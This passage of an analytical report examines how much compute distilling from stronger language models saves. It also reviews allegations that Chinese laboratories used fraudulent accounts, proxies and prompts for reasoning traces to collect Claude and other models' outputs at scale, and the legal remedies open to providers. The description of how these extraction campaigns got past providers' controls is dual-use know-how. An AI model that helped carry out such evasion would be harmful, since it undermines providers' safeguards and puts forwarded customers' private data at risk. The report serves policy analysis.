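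The choice of examples made a large difference. When Muennighoff and colleagues selected 1,000 examples at random, or only for length or variety, the AIME score was about 30 points lower on average than with their final set of 1,000. Training on all 59,000 examples brought no substantial gain over that set. The examples did not all have to be correct. A grading model judged only 53.6% of the solutions in the final set correct, and the researchers kept the others because they wanted the student to learn the process of reasoning.

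Ye and colleagues got a similar result with 817 examples. Their model scored 57.1% on AIME and 94.8% on MATH, compared with 6.5% and 59.2% for an earlier model fine-tuned on about a hundred times as many examples. Because both models were fine-tuned, the comparison does not measure how much the 817 examples raised the base model's scores.

Building these small datasets took more help from strong models than their size suggests. Muennighoff and colleagues generated 59 traces for each one they kept, and used Claude 3.5 Sonnet to grade attempts and sort questions by subject. Ye and colleagues began with tens of millions of problems and used R1 and a 32-billion-parameter model distilled from it, among others, to find the ones that even good reasoning models usually failed to solve. A firm repeating this in a new subject would need many more model outputs than the number of examples in its final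 dataset.

Open projects that aim for broader abilities use much larger datasets. *OpenThoughts* (Guha, Marten et al., 2025) develops recipes for building reasoning datasets, and Olmo 3's developers used OpenThoughts in their own recipe. Lambert calls these two the leading fully open work on fine-tuning for reasoning. Olmo 3's fine-tuning set had 20 billion tokens, nearly five times as many as DeepSeek used for its student models, and Lambert writes in Interconnects that making it ten times larger would be very reasonable.

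Generating synthetic data on this scale can take a lot of compute. Lambert reports that the Olmo 3 team used millions of GPU-hours for it, partly on the Frontier supercomputer. DeepSeek's figure of $5.6 million for training V3 implies about 2.8 million GPU-hours at $2 per GPU-hour. The two figures are not directly comparable because the chips differ, but generating synthetic data for one open model may have taken as many GPU-hours as the whole training of another. So when a firm buys such data, some of the training compute it appears to save was instead used by the provider to generate the data.

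### Skills the base model may already have

Ye and colleagues think a few hundred examples are enough because the base model already has the knowledge and the examples show it how to use that knowledge at length. They think the number needed depends on how complete the base model's knowledge is. If they are right, fine-tuning only brings out an ability the model gained when it was first trained, so a teacher saves little of the compute that matters most, which the base model's developer has already spent.

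*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) suggests that larger datasets do more than this. The paper tested models by giving them many attempts at each problem and counting the problem as solved if any attempt succeeded. This measure can reveal ability that a single attempt would miss, since a model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts has a 92% chance of succeeding at least once in 256. In these experiments, reinforcement learning did not take models beyond what the base model could already do with enough attempts. R1's 7-billion-parameter student, by contrast, stayed well above its base model however many attempts both had. The paper concludes that the student had learned new patterns of reasoning from R1.

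Both findings can be true. Perhaps a thousand examples bring out what a model already knows, while 800,000 teach it something new. What is new to a 7-billion-parameter model might not have been new to a larger one. R1 got much of its ability from reinforcement learning on V3. If reinforcement learning only brings out existing ability, V3's base model already had that ability, and the student gained some of the benefit of V3's larger initial training through R1's text. A count based on training compute would miss this kind of saving. When a firm's own base model already has the skill, the teacher replaces only the reinforcement learning, which for R1-Zero took at most 11% as much compute as the initial training.

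### When distillation beats ordinary training

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), a team mostly at Apple, ran a much more systematic set of experiments in *Distillation Scaling Laws*. They trained students and teachers with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters on up to 512 billion tokens of English web text, and compared each student with a model of the same size that learned directly from the text. The students were trained to match the teacher's full probabilities during the first stage of training, so the results apply most directly to a laboratory that distils its own models.

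Distillation beat ordinary training when the teacher already existed or had other uses and the student's training budget was below a limit that rises with the student's size. Above that limit, ordinary training did as well or better. If a developer had to train a teacher just to produce one student, spending all the compute on ordinary training always worked better. Busbridge and colleagues write that this should not be surprising, since otherwise training through a second model would beat learning directly from the data.

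The result therefore depends on whose compute one counts. In simplified form, the total is:

FLOP ≈ (6 × student parameters × student tokens) + (2 × teacher parameters × student tokens) + (6 × teacher parameters × teacher tokens)

The first term is the compute for training the student, the second is for the teacher to supply probabilities, and the third is for training the teacher. Suppose a student with 3 billion parameters learns on 100 billion tokens from a teacher with 7 billion parameters, which was itself trained on 140 billion tokens. The three terms are then 1.8 × 10^21, 1.4 × 10^21 and 5.9 × 10^21 FLOP, so the student's own training is a fifth of the total. Distillation saves no compute for a laboratory that must do all three parts itself, but a firm that learns from someone else's model may avoid the other four fifths.

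Busbridge and colleagues also found that a teacher's size and the amount of data it had seen affected the student's result only by changing how well the teacher predicted text, and that nothing else about the teacher mattered. For a firm with a tight budget, a small, heavily trained teacher can therefore be as useful as a large one and cheaper to run.

The finding that ordinary training eventually catches up may not hold for reasoning. Busbridge and colleagues measured how well models predict web text, and a teacher trained on web text knows little about it that a student couldn't learn from more web text. A reasoning model's traces contain methods it developed through reinforcement learning, which may be rare on the web. If so, a student might learn them very slowly from web text, and distillation could remain the better choice up to a much larger compute budget. None of the studies discussed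 here includes an experiment of this kind and scale on reasoning traces.

### Long tasks that need tools

Developers now compete on agentic tasks, in which a model works through many steps with tools such as a web browser or a code editor, and the leading models differ more on these tasks than on mathematics or short coding problems. The R1 experiments provide almost no evidence about agentic tasks. DeepSeek wrote that R1 could not use tools such as search engines and calculators, and that the company had not applied reinforcement learning extensively to software engineering because each test took too long. R1 solved 49.2% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software repairs, against 42.0% for V3. The gain was much larger in mathematics, where R1 scored 79.8% on AIME, against 39.2% for V3.

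*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) explains that a student's errors in copying its teacher compound over the many steps of an agentic task. It also describes small students that learned more from a weaker teacher's short reasoning than from a frontier model's long traces. In the experiment by Ma and colleagues described earlier, fine-tuning on text trailed on-policy distillation by the widest margin in software engineering.

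A student model can resemble its teacher on these tasks without being as capable. *When Agents Look the Same* (2026) compares the tool use of Claude Sonnet 4.5 with that of a 14-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model trained on 200 customer-service tasks that Claude had carried out. Training raised the student's similarity score for how one tool call depends on another by 0.27, to 0.99, where 1 is a perfect match. Two other similarity scores rose by only 0.05 and 0.08. The students of 2023 were similarly uneven, copying ChatGPT's lists without gaining its knowledge. The similarity scores don't show how many more of the tasks the Qwen model could complete after training.

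A student isn't always limited to its teacher's level either. *Beyond the Teacher* (2026) found that in on-policy distillation on agentic tasks, a smaller and initially much weaker student can substantially overtake its teacher partway through training. The student then loses much of this lead because the teacher keeps correcting choices that already worked. The peak comes at different times for different tasks, so the developer can't simply stop training at the best moment. The finding is most useful to laboratories that distil their own models, but it suggests that even with the same student and teacher, the compute saved depends on when the developer stops training.

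### Epoch AI's estimate of the saving

In April 2026 Epoch AI tried to combine this evidence into a single estimate. It asked whether labs with a tenth of the leaders' compute could keep up by using it more efficiently. That gap is realistic, since Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese companies MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined.

Epoch AI considers training on a stronger model's outputs the most compelling explanation of how smaller laboratories could keep up with the leaders. It doubts that new algorithms help the smaller laboratories more than the leaders, because the leaders can afford more experiments and higher salaries. It also doubts that copying published or leaked ideas helps them more, because the leaders copy too and a follower who learns of an idea still needs months to train a model with it.

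Epoch AI then looked at the Qwen models distilled from R1. Distillation reduced the initial training compute needed for a given score by several times on GPQA and by multiple orders of magnitude on MATH. The rough comparison earlier in this section gave a smaller saving on MATH, about twentyfold, so these ratios depend heavily on which models and scores are matched. Epoch AI found the difference in savings between the two tests suspicious. Savings that vary so widely probably reflect how well the training examples suit a particular test, so Epoch AI looked for models that had kept their abilities across a broad range of tasks.

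The evidence for broad ability is weaker. Olmo 3 outperformed the best open models of its size on several benchmarks with a sixth of the training tokens and so, by the usual rule, about a sixth of the compute. But Olmo 3's developers changed many things besides distillation, and Epoch AI treats a sixfold saving as the upper limit on what distillation contributed. OpenAI's "mini" models run fast enough that Epoch AI thinks they may have several times fewer parameters than the models OpenAI distilled them from, and human voters preferred GPT-5 to GPT-5-mini only about 56% of the time. Such votes may overstate the mini models' ability, because in 2023 raters also judged student models nearly equal to ChatGPT, but the students fell further behind on tests of knowledge. Epoch AI notes that the mini models do worse on tasks that depend on recalling facts.

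Epoch AI concludes from this that distillation could let a laboratory get very close to the broad abilities of frontier models with several times less compute, though it doubts that the saving reaches ten times.

| Part of the argument | How well supported |
|---|---|
| R1's students score far higher than ordinary models of similar size | Measured |
| Several times less compute on GPQA, and orders of magnitude less on MATH | Calculated from measured scores, for two tests |
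| Six times fewer tokens for Olmo 3 | Measured, but for the whole recipe and not for distillation alone |
| OpenAI's mini models are several times smaller | Guessed from their speed |
| Savings in tokens and parameters translate into similar savings in compute | Assumed, and Epoch AI says the conversion is unclear |
| A several-fold saving across broad ability, probably less than tenfold | Judgement, which Epoch AI calls a weak guess |

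The compute saved also depends on how much of the teacher's performance the student must keep. For broad ability, Epoch AI looked for students that kept about 95%. R1's 32-billion-parameter student used nearly as much training compute as R1 but met that standard on only one of three tests, keeping 97% of its teacher's score on MATH, 91% on AIME and 87% on GPQA. Epoch AI would be surprised if a student a hundred times smaller than its teacher could keep the same broad abilities.

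The best-documented experiments may overstate what a firm could do today, because they used an open teacher that shows all of its reasoning, and providers of closed models now often hide it. But academic projects have small budgets and seldom follow fine-tuning with the extensive reinforcement learning that a company would add, so their results may also be too low. A company could also combine distillation with better engineering, so its total compute saving relative to the leaders could be larger than the several-fold saving from distillation alone.

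If the saving is fivefold, a firm with a tenth of the leaders' compute would be roughly level with a firm that has half their compute and no teacher model. It would still be behind, but perhaps by months instead of a generation of models. A firm with a hundredth of the leaders' compute would probably remain far from the frontier in general ability. Epoch AI points out that the saving may be much larger for a single skill. To someone worried about models that are good at finding software flaws, a firm near the frontier in that skill alone may matter as much as one that matches the leaders in everything.

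## What DeepSeek and other accused firms are said to have taken

To make the several-fold saving that Epoch AI estimates, a firm needs many outputs from a stronger model. American AI companies and officials have accused eight Chinese firms of secretly collecting such outputs. The accusers have fairly strong evidence that most of these firms collected a large amount. They have published much less evidence that the outputs improved any released model, which is what matters for counting potential releasers.

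### The first accusation against DeepSeek

Around the time R1 came out in January 2025, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of copying its models. According to Lambert in Interconnects, OpenAI believed that DeepSeek had bypassed its controls and taken reasoning traces, which OpenAI does not normally show to customers. In February 2026, OpenAI sent a memo with its complaints to the House of Representatives' committee on China.

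If OpenAI is right, R1 got part of its reasoning ability from o1, which OpenAI had released a few months earlier. DeepSeek denies this, although it acknowledges that V3's web data contained answers by OpenAI's models. In exchanges with referees, which *Nature* published with the R1 paper in September 2025, DeepSeek's researchers wrote that R1 had not learned by copying reasoning examples from OpenAI's models.

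R1-Zero gives the denial some support, because it shows that DeepSeek could teach a model to reason without o1's traces. It doesn't rule out that DeepSeek used some of them for R1, where even a few could have saved time. Settling the question would require OpenAI's logs or DeepSeek's training data, and neither is public.

### Anthropic's figures of February 2026

Anthropic published the first detailed numbers in February 2026. It reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. An exchange is one request and the model's answer to it. Anthropic attributed over 13 million exchanges to MiniMax, over 3.4 million to Moonshot and over 150,000 to DeepSeek.

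Anthropic identified the firms from network addresses, technical details attached to the requests, and in some cases reports from other companies that had seen the same behaviour. The details in Moonshot's requests matched the public profiles of its senior staff, and Anthropic traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers. Anthropic found MiniMax's campaign while it was still running and checked its timing against MiniMax's published product plans. MiniMax moved nearly half its traffic to a new Anthropic model within 24 hours of the model's release.

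Anthropic did not publish the underlying records, so outsiders cannot check its account. It competes with these firms and campaigns for the export controls that limit them. It also does not sell Claude in China, so a Chinese laboratory would break its rules by using Claude even for ordinary programming. The evidence of distillation is instead the pattern of use. Anthropic describes hundreds of coordinated accounts sending tens of thousands of variations on one prompt, all aimed at the same narrow skill. A company that only wanted help with its work would have little reason to do that.

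MiniMax concentrated on coding and tool use. Moonshot had wider interests, including data analysis, computer vision and agents that operate a computer, and later tried to reconstruct Claude's reasoning traces. DeepSeek had Claude grade answers and write out possible reasoning behind an answer Claude had already given. A student model can learn from this reconstructed reasoning, though it may differ from the reasoning that led Claude to the answer.

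DeepSeek's share was less than 1% of the exchanges. Lambert thinks these exchanges would have a negligible effect on DeepSeek's next model, and that a small team probably did the work without most of the company knowing. DeepSeek's own methods suggest he is right about the scale. To train R1's helpfulness grader alone, DeepSeek had V3 make at least 264,000 comparisons, four for each of the 66,000 pairs it kept, which is more than all the DeepSeek exchanges Anthropic found.

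This small share may understate DeepSeek's use, because it counts only the exchanges with Claude that Anthropic detected and could attribute. Lambert himself says it is hard to know how much these laboratories used American models without anyone tracking it. If Anthropic had caught a tenth of DeepSeek's use, the total would be 1.5 million exchanges, enough for a serious fine-tuning dataset. Even a small number of exchanges could still matter, because a firm needs far fewer examples for a narrow skill than for broad ability, as the s1 project showed with 1,000 reasoning traces.

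### The White House memo and the September advisory

The US government adopted the accusation in April 2026. In a memo to federal agencies quoted by PC Gamer, Michael Kratsios of the White House blamed "foreign entities, principally based in China". ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* quotes his claim that these entities used "tens of thousands of proxy accounts". The State Department then sent a cable naming DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, according to TechRadar's *‘Extraction and distillation’*.

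Anthropic named the same three firms in February and said then that it was sharing technical evidence with the authorities, so the cable may rest partly on that evidence. CyberScoop reports that in June Kratsios accused Moonshot of distilling Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's most capable generally available model.

The fullest official account is *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026), the September advisory from the NSA, CISA and FBI that named six firms. The agencies put the total at "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges/requests" since at least late 2024.

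| Firm | Period the agencies give | Models it is said to have distilled | Its own models said to have benefited |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Late 2024 to mid-2025 | 12 from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI | V3 and R1 |
| Moonshot | Since mid-2025 | 18 from the same four companies | Kimi K2 and K3 |
| Alibaba | Late 2025 | Several Claude models and GPT-5 | Qwen |
| MiniMax | Late 2025 | Claude and Gemini models | M2 |
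| StepFun | Late 2025 to early 2026 | Claude models and the GPT-5 family | Step 4 |
| Zhipu AI | By mid-2026 | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Not specified |

The list for DeepSeek doesn't fit well with the claim about R1, because at least eight of the 12 models came out after R1, including Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4. Three of them (GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5) came out in August or September 2025, after the agencies' end date of mid-2025. DeepSeek released several updates to V3 and R1 during 2025, and the agencies may mean those updates. If so, most of the list is irrelevant to the original V3 and R1.

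The list does not include OpenAI's o1, the model whose traces would have been most useful for building R1. The subjects DeepSeek is said to have distilled include law, creative writing, question answering and tool use, but not mathematics or competitive programming, where R1 did best. The agencies may have unpublished evidence, but the list gives little support to the idea that R1 learned to reason from an American model.

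Moonshot's list has similar oddities. It includes GPT-oss-20b, which OpenAI released as an open-weight model. It also counts Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image twice, once under its nickname, Nano Banana. These mistakes don't make the main accusation false, but they are a reason not to rely on the advisory for details of which model was trained on which other model's outputs.

The agencies also describe uses of American models that are not distillation. They say MiniMax used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to write and review MiniMax's software. This may have helped MiniMax build its models faster, but it did not by itself transfer any of Claude's abilities to the weights MiniMax could publish.

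### Anthropic's figures of September 2026

Two days after the advisory, Anthropic published far larger numbers in its *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026), which describes campaigns by seven Chinese laboratories since February and gives totals for five of them. The table's daily averages for Alibaba and Moonshot assume that both laboratories were active throughout the three months.

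| Firm | Period in 2026 | Exchanges | Average per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | May to July | Over 151 million | 1.6 million |
| Moonshot | May to July | Over 23 million | 250,000 |
| DeepSeek | 14 days in July | Over 12.1 million | 860,000 |
| Zhipu AI | 17 days in June and July | Over 3.4 million | 200,000 |
| Xiaomi | 20 days in March and April | Over 400,000 | 20,000 |

DeepSeek no longer looks like a minor user. In two weeks it made about eighty times as many exchanges as Anthropic had attributed to it in February, at more than three times Moonshot's average daily rate. DeepSeek may have greatly increased its use, or Anthropic may have been missing most of it. The figures don't show which, but either way the February split between firms is weak evidence of how much each has taken.

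Anthropic calls Alibaba's campaign the largest it has measured. At the campaign's peak, Alibaba had nearly 3 million exchanges a day with Claude through more than 3,500 accounts. It instructed Claude to write out its reasoning before each answer, saved the results, and converted them into examples for supervised fine-tuning. The tasks included software engineering, long projects, and writing the low-level code that makes AI chips run efficiently.

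Anthropic also says that Moonshot and DeepSeek secretly forwarded some of their customers' requests to Claude. Moonshot's customers received Claude's answers believing they came from Kimi, and the firm forwarded almost 300,000 requests in one ten-day period. DeepSeek did the same with selected customers who were using outside coding tools. Both firms saved exchanges for training. Xiaomi saved its customers' conversations with its own models and later ran them through Claude, but it did not show customers Claude's answers.

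Good prompts are hard to find, and a firm that forwards its customers' work gets realistic tasks without having to invent them. But forwarding the work puts those customers' private information at risk. Anthropic says the forwarded material included passwords, company documents and personal details, and that the customers were probably not told.

If Anthropic is right, anyone who judged Kimi through Moonshot's own service may sometimes have been judging Claude. The total number of requests Moonshot handled is not public, so it is impossible to say how often this may have happened. A tester who downloads a model's published weights and runs them gets only that model's answers, so the resulting scores are better evidence of what a developer could release.

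Exchange counts can overstate or understate what a firm took. Most of Zhipu AI's exchanges cleaned up reasoning it had already collected, so they added few new examples. Some accounts Alibaba used also carried requests from DeepSeek and Xiaomi, which makes it harder to divide the traffic among the firms. The totals in the table also exclude any Claude outputs that laboratories obtained without contacting Anthropic. Anthropic says SenseTime bought records of other people's conversations with Claude from data sellers. It also says MiniMax set up a shell company that resells access to American models and offers no Chinese ones, apparently to collect its customers' exchanges.

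Anthropic and the agencies both name five of the same firms. The agencies also name StepFun, and Anthropic also names Xiaomi and SenseTime. These differences suggest that the agencies were not simply repeating Anthropic's findings, although the two have probably shared evidence about the five firms they both name.

The agencies and Anthropic differ more seriously over Moonshot. The agencies say that Moonshot extracted "significant" data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic, which has the records of Fable 5's use, says that the campaigns it detected targeted its Opus models and that Moonshot sent most of its forwarded requests to Opus. It does not mention Moonshot collecting data from Fable 5. This fits Lambert's view that Fable 5 came out too late to affect K3, though Moonshot could have reached Fable 5 through a reseller.

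### From exchanges to tokens

Lambert converted the February figures to tokens, the usual measure of training data, by assuming 10,000 to 25,000 tokens per exchange. On that assumption, the 16.4 million exchanges attributed to Moonshot and MiniMax come to between 160 and 410 billion tokens, compared with 20 billion in Olmo 3's fine-tuning set. Lambert thinks the larger amount could meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training. DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges come to at most 3.8 billion tokens, less than the 4.31 billion in the examples it used to train R1's student models.

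The estimate depends heavily on the length of an exchange. Lambert's range suits long answers to hard questions, but MiniMax was mainly interested in coding agents, which work in many short steps and usually resend the whole history of the task to the model at each step. Suppose a task takes 50 steps and each adds 1,000 tokens. The exchanges then average 25,500 tokens, slightly above the top of Lambert's range, and total about 1.3 million. Without the repetition, the finished record of the task has only 50,000 tokens.

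Counting only the 1,000 new tokens in each exchange would reduce the February total for Moonshot and MiniMax to 16.4 billion, slightly less than Olmo 3's set. Assuming 5,355 tokens per exchange, the average length of DeepSeek's own fine-tuning examples, would give 88 billion. The agencies' phrase "billions of tokens across millions of exchanges" also suggests about a thousand tokens each, though they probably did not mean it as a calculation.

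The September figures are large enough that the conclusion changes less:

| Firm | At 1,000 tokens per exchange | At 10,000–25,000 tokens per exchange |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba | 151 billion | 1.5–3.8 trillion |
| Moonshot | 23 billion | 230–575 billion |
| DeepSeek | 12 billion | 121–303 billion |
| Zhipu AI | 3.4 billion | 34–85 billion |
| Xiaomi | 0.4 billion | 4–10 billion |

Even on the low estimate, Alibaba collected more than seven times as much text as Olmo 3's developers used for fine-tuning, and DeepSeek collected nearly three times as much in two weeks as it had used to train R1's student models. The high estimate for Alibaba is harder to believe as a measure of useful text, since it would be 8% to 21% of the 18 trillion tokens that Alibaba used in the first stage of Qwen2.5's training. It may still be about right as a measure of traffic. The Chinese financial journalist 许 (2026)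 reports in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* that Anthropic says it has turned away trillions of tokens of paid traffic from distillers.

These totals measure raw material, and a careful developer discards much of what it collects, as the s1 project did. Some of the accused firms also used Claude to grade answers or clean data, which can use many tokens but leave few to train on. Lambert calls quantity "a pretty crude way to measure impact". The totals show that the larger campaigns could have supplied a full fine-tuning dataset, but they are weak evidence of its quality.

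### What the $5.6 million covered

Many people concluded from DeepSeek's $5.6 million figure for V3 that a near-frontier model had become cheap. The agencies object that the figure leaves out the "true cost" of distilled data.

The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report*, which the agencies cite, calculates the figure as what it would have cost to rent the chips for 2.788 million GPU-hours at $2 an hour. The first stage of training took 2.664 million of those hours, teaching the model to handle longer documents took 119,000, and fine-tuning and reinforcement learning took only 5,000. DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the official training run, not earlier research and experiments. It also excludes salaries and R1, whose data and two main training runs would add about $294,000 at the same hourly price.

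The number was not the cost of creating V3 from nothing. DeepSeek did not present it that way, though many people who repeated it did. The agencies have a different objection, and whether it matters depends on what they mean by the true cost of data.

If the agencies mean what DeepSeek paid for outputs, the correction to the published figure is probably small. At an illustrative price of $10 per million tokens, a dataset as large as Olmo 3's would cost $200,000, less than 4% of that figure. DeepSeek would have had to buy 560 billion tokens at that price to double the figure. If the agencies mean what American companies spent on developing the models that wrote the text, the correction could be enormous, but its size would depend on how much of a teacher model's cost is assigned to each student model.

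The dates weaken the objection in either case. DeepSeek released V3 in December 2024, so its cost cannot be missing data from Claude 3.7, GPT-5 or the other later models on the agencies' list. It could be missing only outputs that DeepSeek collected before then, such as those of GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and the agencies do not say how many there were.

For a compute-based count, the 2.788 million GPU-hours matter more than the price. They are consistent with the estimate of 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP for V3's training compute, and the advisory does not dispute them. Repeating V3's training would take roughly that much compute, whatever a firm had paid for its data.

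### Replies from China

Chinese officials have rejected the accusations. The Chinese embassy called the April memo "pure slander", PC Gamer reports. In September an embassy spokesman, Liu Chang, called the advisory a deliberate attack on China's AI development, according to The Next Web. Caixin's *Anthropic称中国大模型泄露中国用户数据给其模型用于“蒸馏”训练* (2026) reports that China's commerce ministry said the American charges had no factual or legal basis.

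In private, Chinese officials were more open to discussion. US Commerce Department officials raised the matter with Chinese regulators in Chengdu in July, according to a Reuters story carried by AsiaOne. A US official said the Chinese side defended distillation as a standard technique and was open to acting where the conduct amounted to theft of intellectual property, but promised nothing specific. Chinese officials can consistently hold that distillation is normal and that the accusations of theft are false, but their reported position is not a denial that Chinese firms train on the outputs of American models.

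The Next Web reports that none of the six firms in the advisory responded to its requests for comment. Their silence is weak evidence either way, because a firm that admitted collecting outputs could face lawsuits or sanctions, and one that denied it in detail might have to reveal where its training data came from.

The agencies write that the campaigns took place "likely with Chinese government awareness", which is a weaker claim than saying that Beijing ordered them.

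### What Reuters found in Chinese documents

In November 2026, Reuters published a review based on Chinese organisations' own writing rather than their accusers' claims. It covered more than 300 academic papers, patents, company filings, job advertisements and government documents. Reuters concluded that the use of outputs from American models had spread from academic experiments to ordinary industrial practice. Companies have built software to automate the process, and specialised workers prepare the material for training.

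Three of the papers give useful detail:

- In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1. They used GPT-4o mini to translate them and trained Alibaba's Qwen2.5-72B further on 10,750 examples in two languages.
- In April 2025, Alibaba researchers described using GPT-4 and GPT-4o to write training material in languages other than Chinese. They refined and scored the answers before training smaller Qwen models on them.
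- In February 2026, researchers from the same university and the delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for dividing programming problems among several AI agents, then used the plans to train a smaller model to do this.

The researchers described this work openly, so there is little reason to doubt that they trained on outputs from American models. Their papers also show how ordinary the practice is. But none of the projects was on the scale of the campaign Anthropic describes, and they aimed to teach particular skills to existing or smaller models. The Meituan project used GPT-4o almost two years after OpenAI released it, when much stronger models were available. That fits Lambert's observation that the strongest model is not always the best teacher.

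The researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University warned that relying too much on distillation could discourage original work and leave developers waiting for other companies' breakthroughs. Wildeford and Bearman make much the same argument from an American perspective.

Reuters found government documents that encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper for manufacturers, but none that direct companies to distil American models. This is consistent with the agencies' cautious wording about government awareness. Much of the distillation Beijing promotes may use Chinese models as teachers, since DeepSeek, Alibaba and others publish strong models that any manufacturer can download.

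### From collected outputs to better models

These campaigns can explain a model's performance only if the firm collected the outputs, trained on them, released the resulting model, and got a better model than it would have had otherwise. The public evidence is weaker for each successive step.

The claim that model outputs were collected is the best supported, because a provider can see the requests that reach its servers. Attributing those requests to a firm is harder, but Anthropic's evidence from several of the campaigns is specific, and the Chinese papers confirm that the general practice exists.

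Training takes place on the firm's own computers, where a provider normally cannot see it. Anthropic nevertheless states that Alibaba used Claude's reasoning to train Qwen 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7. It does not explain how it knows, but it could plausibly have learned this from other requests, since Alibaba also had Claude help develop its internal software for building models. SenseTime had Claude write its distillation software and start and monitor training runs. A provider can learn a good deal from such requests about what a firm is training, so Anthropic's claims about how firms used Claude's outputs are more credible than they would be if it had only counted requests.

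Zhipu AI is the clearest example of a campaign that Anthropic connects with a particular release and a dangerous skill. Before releasing GLM-5.3, the firm used public records of software flaws to build hacking challenges. It collected solutions from another American company's model and had Claude Opus 4.6 grade them. This gave Zhipu AI tasks, a teacher and a grader, most of what a developer needs for distillation. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) cites this case as a reason to worry about distilled models with weak safeguards. But Anthropic has given no figure for how much the campaign improved GLM-5.3's ability to find flaws.

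No accuser has published a figure for how much any of the named models gained from American outputs. Measuring the gain would require training the same model twice, with and without those outputs, and only the firm that built it could do that. Comparing a new model with its predecessor is a poor substitute, because developers change the base model, the data and the reinforcement learning at the same time.

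Anthropic reports from its own experiments that distillation can greatly improve a model's coding, reasoning and tool use with fewer exchanges than these firms collected. It also found that a student model can gain dangerous abilities in biology or hacking from exchanges that contain little about either subject. In one test that 许 reports, a student trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning solved 80.4% of the software repair tasks in SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8% when trained on summaries of that reasoning.

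The difference of 8.6 points shows that full reasoning traces are worth the effort some firms made to get them. It captures only part of the effect of distillation, since both versions learned from Claude. The student's success also depended on its base model and on how well Anthropic's researchers, who know Claude better than outsiders do, chose the examples. A Chinese laboratory working with partly hidden reasoning and interrupted access might gain less, or might gain more if it added reinforcement learning after the fine-tuning.

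Better evidence may come from the models these firms release next. In October Anthropic wrote that early results suggested its new defences had reduced the data distillers collect from Claude by about 90% to 99%. If that is correct and the firms do not find equally good models to distill, those that relied heavily on Claude should improve more slowly at coding and tool use than those that did not. Xiaomi, with 400,000 known exchanges, should then be affected much less than Alibaba, with 151 million.

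## Whether providers can stop others training on their outputs

The large American providers all have contracts that forbid customers from training competing models on their outputs. These contracts give a provider grounds to close an account, but they do not bind anyone who never accepted them, and they are hard to enforce against a company in China. Providers therefore also try to make their outputs harder to collect and less useful for training. A provider can also withhold its best model from the general public. Some policy writers want the US government to penalise firms that collect outputs anyway.

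### What the contracts forbid

OpenAI's May 2025 agreement for business customers forbids them from using outputs to develop AI models that compete with OpenAI's products. The two exceptions are training a model that classifies or organises data, as long as the customer does not distribute or sell it, and fine-tuning OpenAI's own models through OpenAI's service. OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*, which cover consumers, contain the same ban on competing models and also forbid automated extraction of outputs.

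Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service*, as they stood in November 2026, forbid customers to train competing models without Anthropic's approval or to help anyone else do so. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* of March 2026 also ban using Gemini to develop competing models. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic defines competition in these documents. A hospital could probably use Claude's answers to train a small model that sorts its letters, but a start-up that used them to train a general coding assistant would probably breach Anthropic's terms.

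OpenAI and Anthropic both give customers ownership of the outputs but make them promise not to train competing models on them. That promise binds only the customer. If a customer publishes a million of Claude's answers and another firm trains on them, Anthropic could act against the customer but would have no contract with the other firm. The same problem arises when a laboratory buys records of other people's conversations, as Anthropic says SenseTime did.

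The usual penalty for a customer who breaks the rules is losing the account. Damages are a weaker threat. Anthropic's terms limit each side's liability to what the customer paid in the previous twelve months, and exclude lost profits. Read literally, this means a distiller that had spent $2 million on Claude in that period could owe Anthropic no more than $2 million for breach of contract, although an arbitrator might refuse to apply the cap to a customer who had committed fraud. OpenAI's agreement does not apply its cap to wilful misconduct. Both companies would normally have to pursue damages in private arbitration, but either could ask a court to order a distiller to stop.

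Many open-weight licences allow what these contracts forbid. DeepSeek released R1 under the MIT licence, which imposes almost no conditions, and stated that users may distil it to train other models. Apache 2.0, which Alibaba uses for many Qwen models and OpenAI for its GPT-oss models, puts no limits on training with outputs. Meta banned the use of Llama 3's outputs to improve other language models, but from Llama 3.1 onwards it has allowed this if the new model's name begins with "Llama". A firm that complies with these licences can distil the models without secret accounts. The US agencies' list of models that Moonshot distilled includes GPT-oss-20b, although OpenAI's licence for that model permits distillation.

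### Copyright, trade secrets and computer access

*License to Distill*, a legal analysis by the investment firm Variant, sorts the claims a provider could bring into copyright, breach of contract, and torts and other statutes. Copyright looks the least promising, because US law protects works of human authorship and a model's answers may not qualify. Even if some do, OpenAI and Anthropic assign any rights they hold in them to the customer. Anthropic does so only for customers who comply with its terms, so it might keep any rights it has against a distiller.

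Trade-secret law protects valuable information that its owner has taken reasonable steps to keep secret. A provider sells its model's ordinary answers to anyone with an account, so it is hard to call them secret. Hidden reasoning traces are more likely to qualify, since the provider tries to conceal them. Just Security's *The Case for Imposing Costs on China’s AI Distillation Campaigns* calls the status of systematically extracted outputs a novel question.

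The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a US law against unauthorised access to computers, may fit better, because the accused firms used fraudulent credentials to get around restrictions. The argument is probably strongest against a firm that returns after a provider has banned it. But Just Security notes that US prosecutors would struggle to enforce a criminal charge against people in China under any law. *美國防堵AI模型竊取法案引疑慮 恐阻礙創新* (何, 2026) reports that the White House, in its April memo, also considers this Act and the federal trade-secrets statute inadequate against large-scale distillation.

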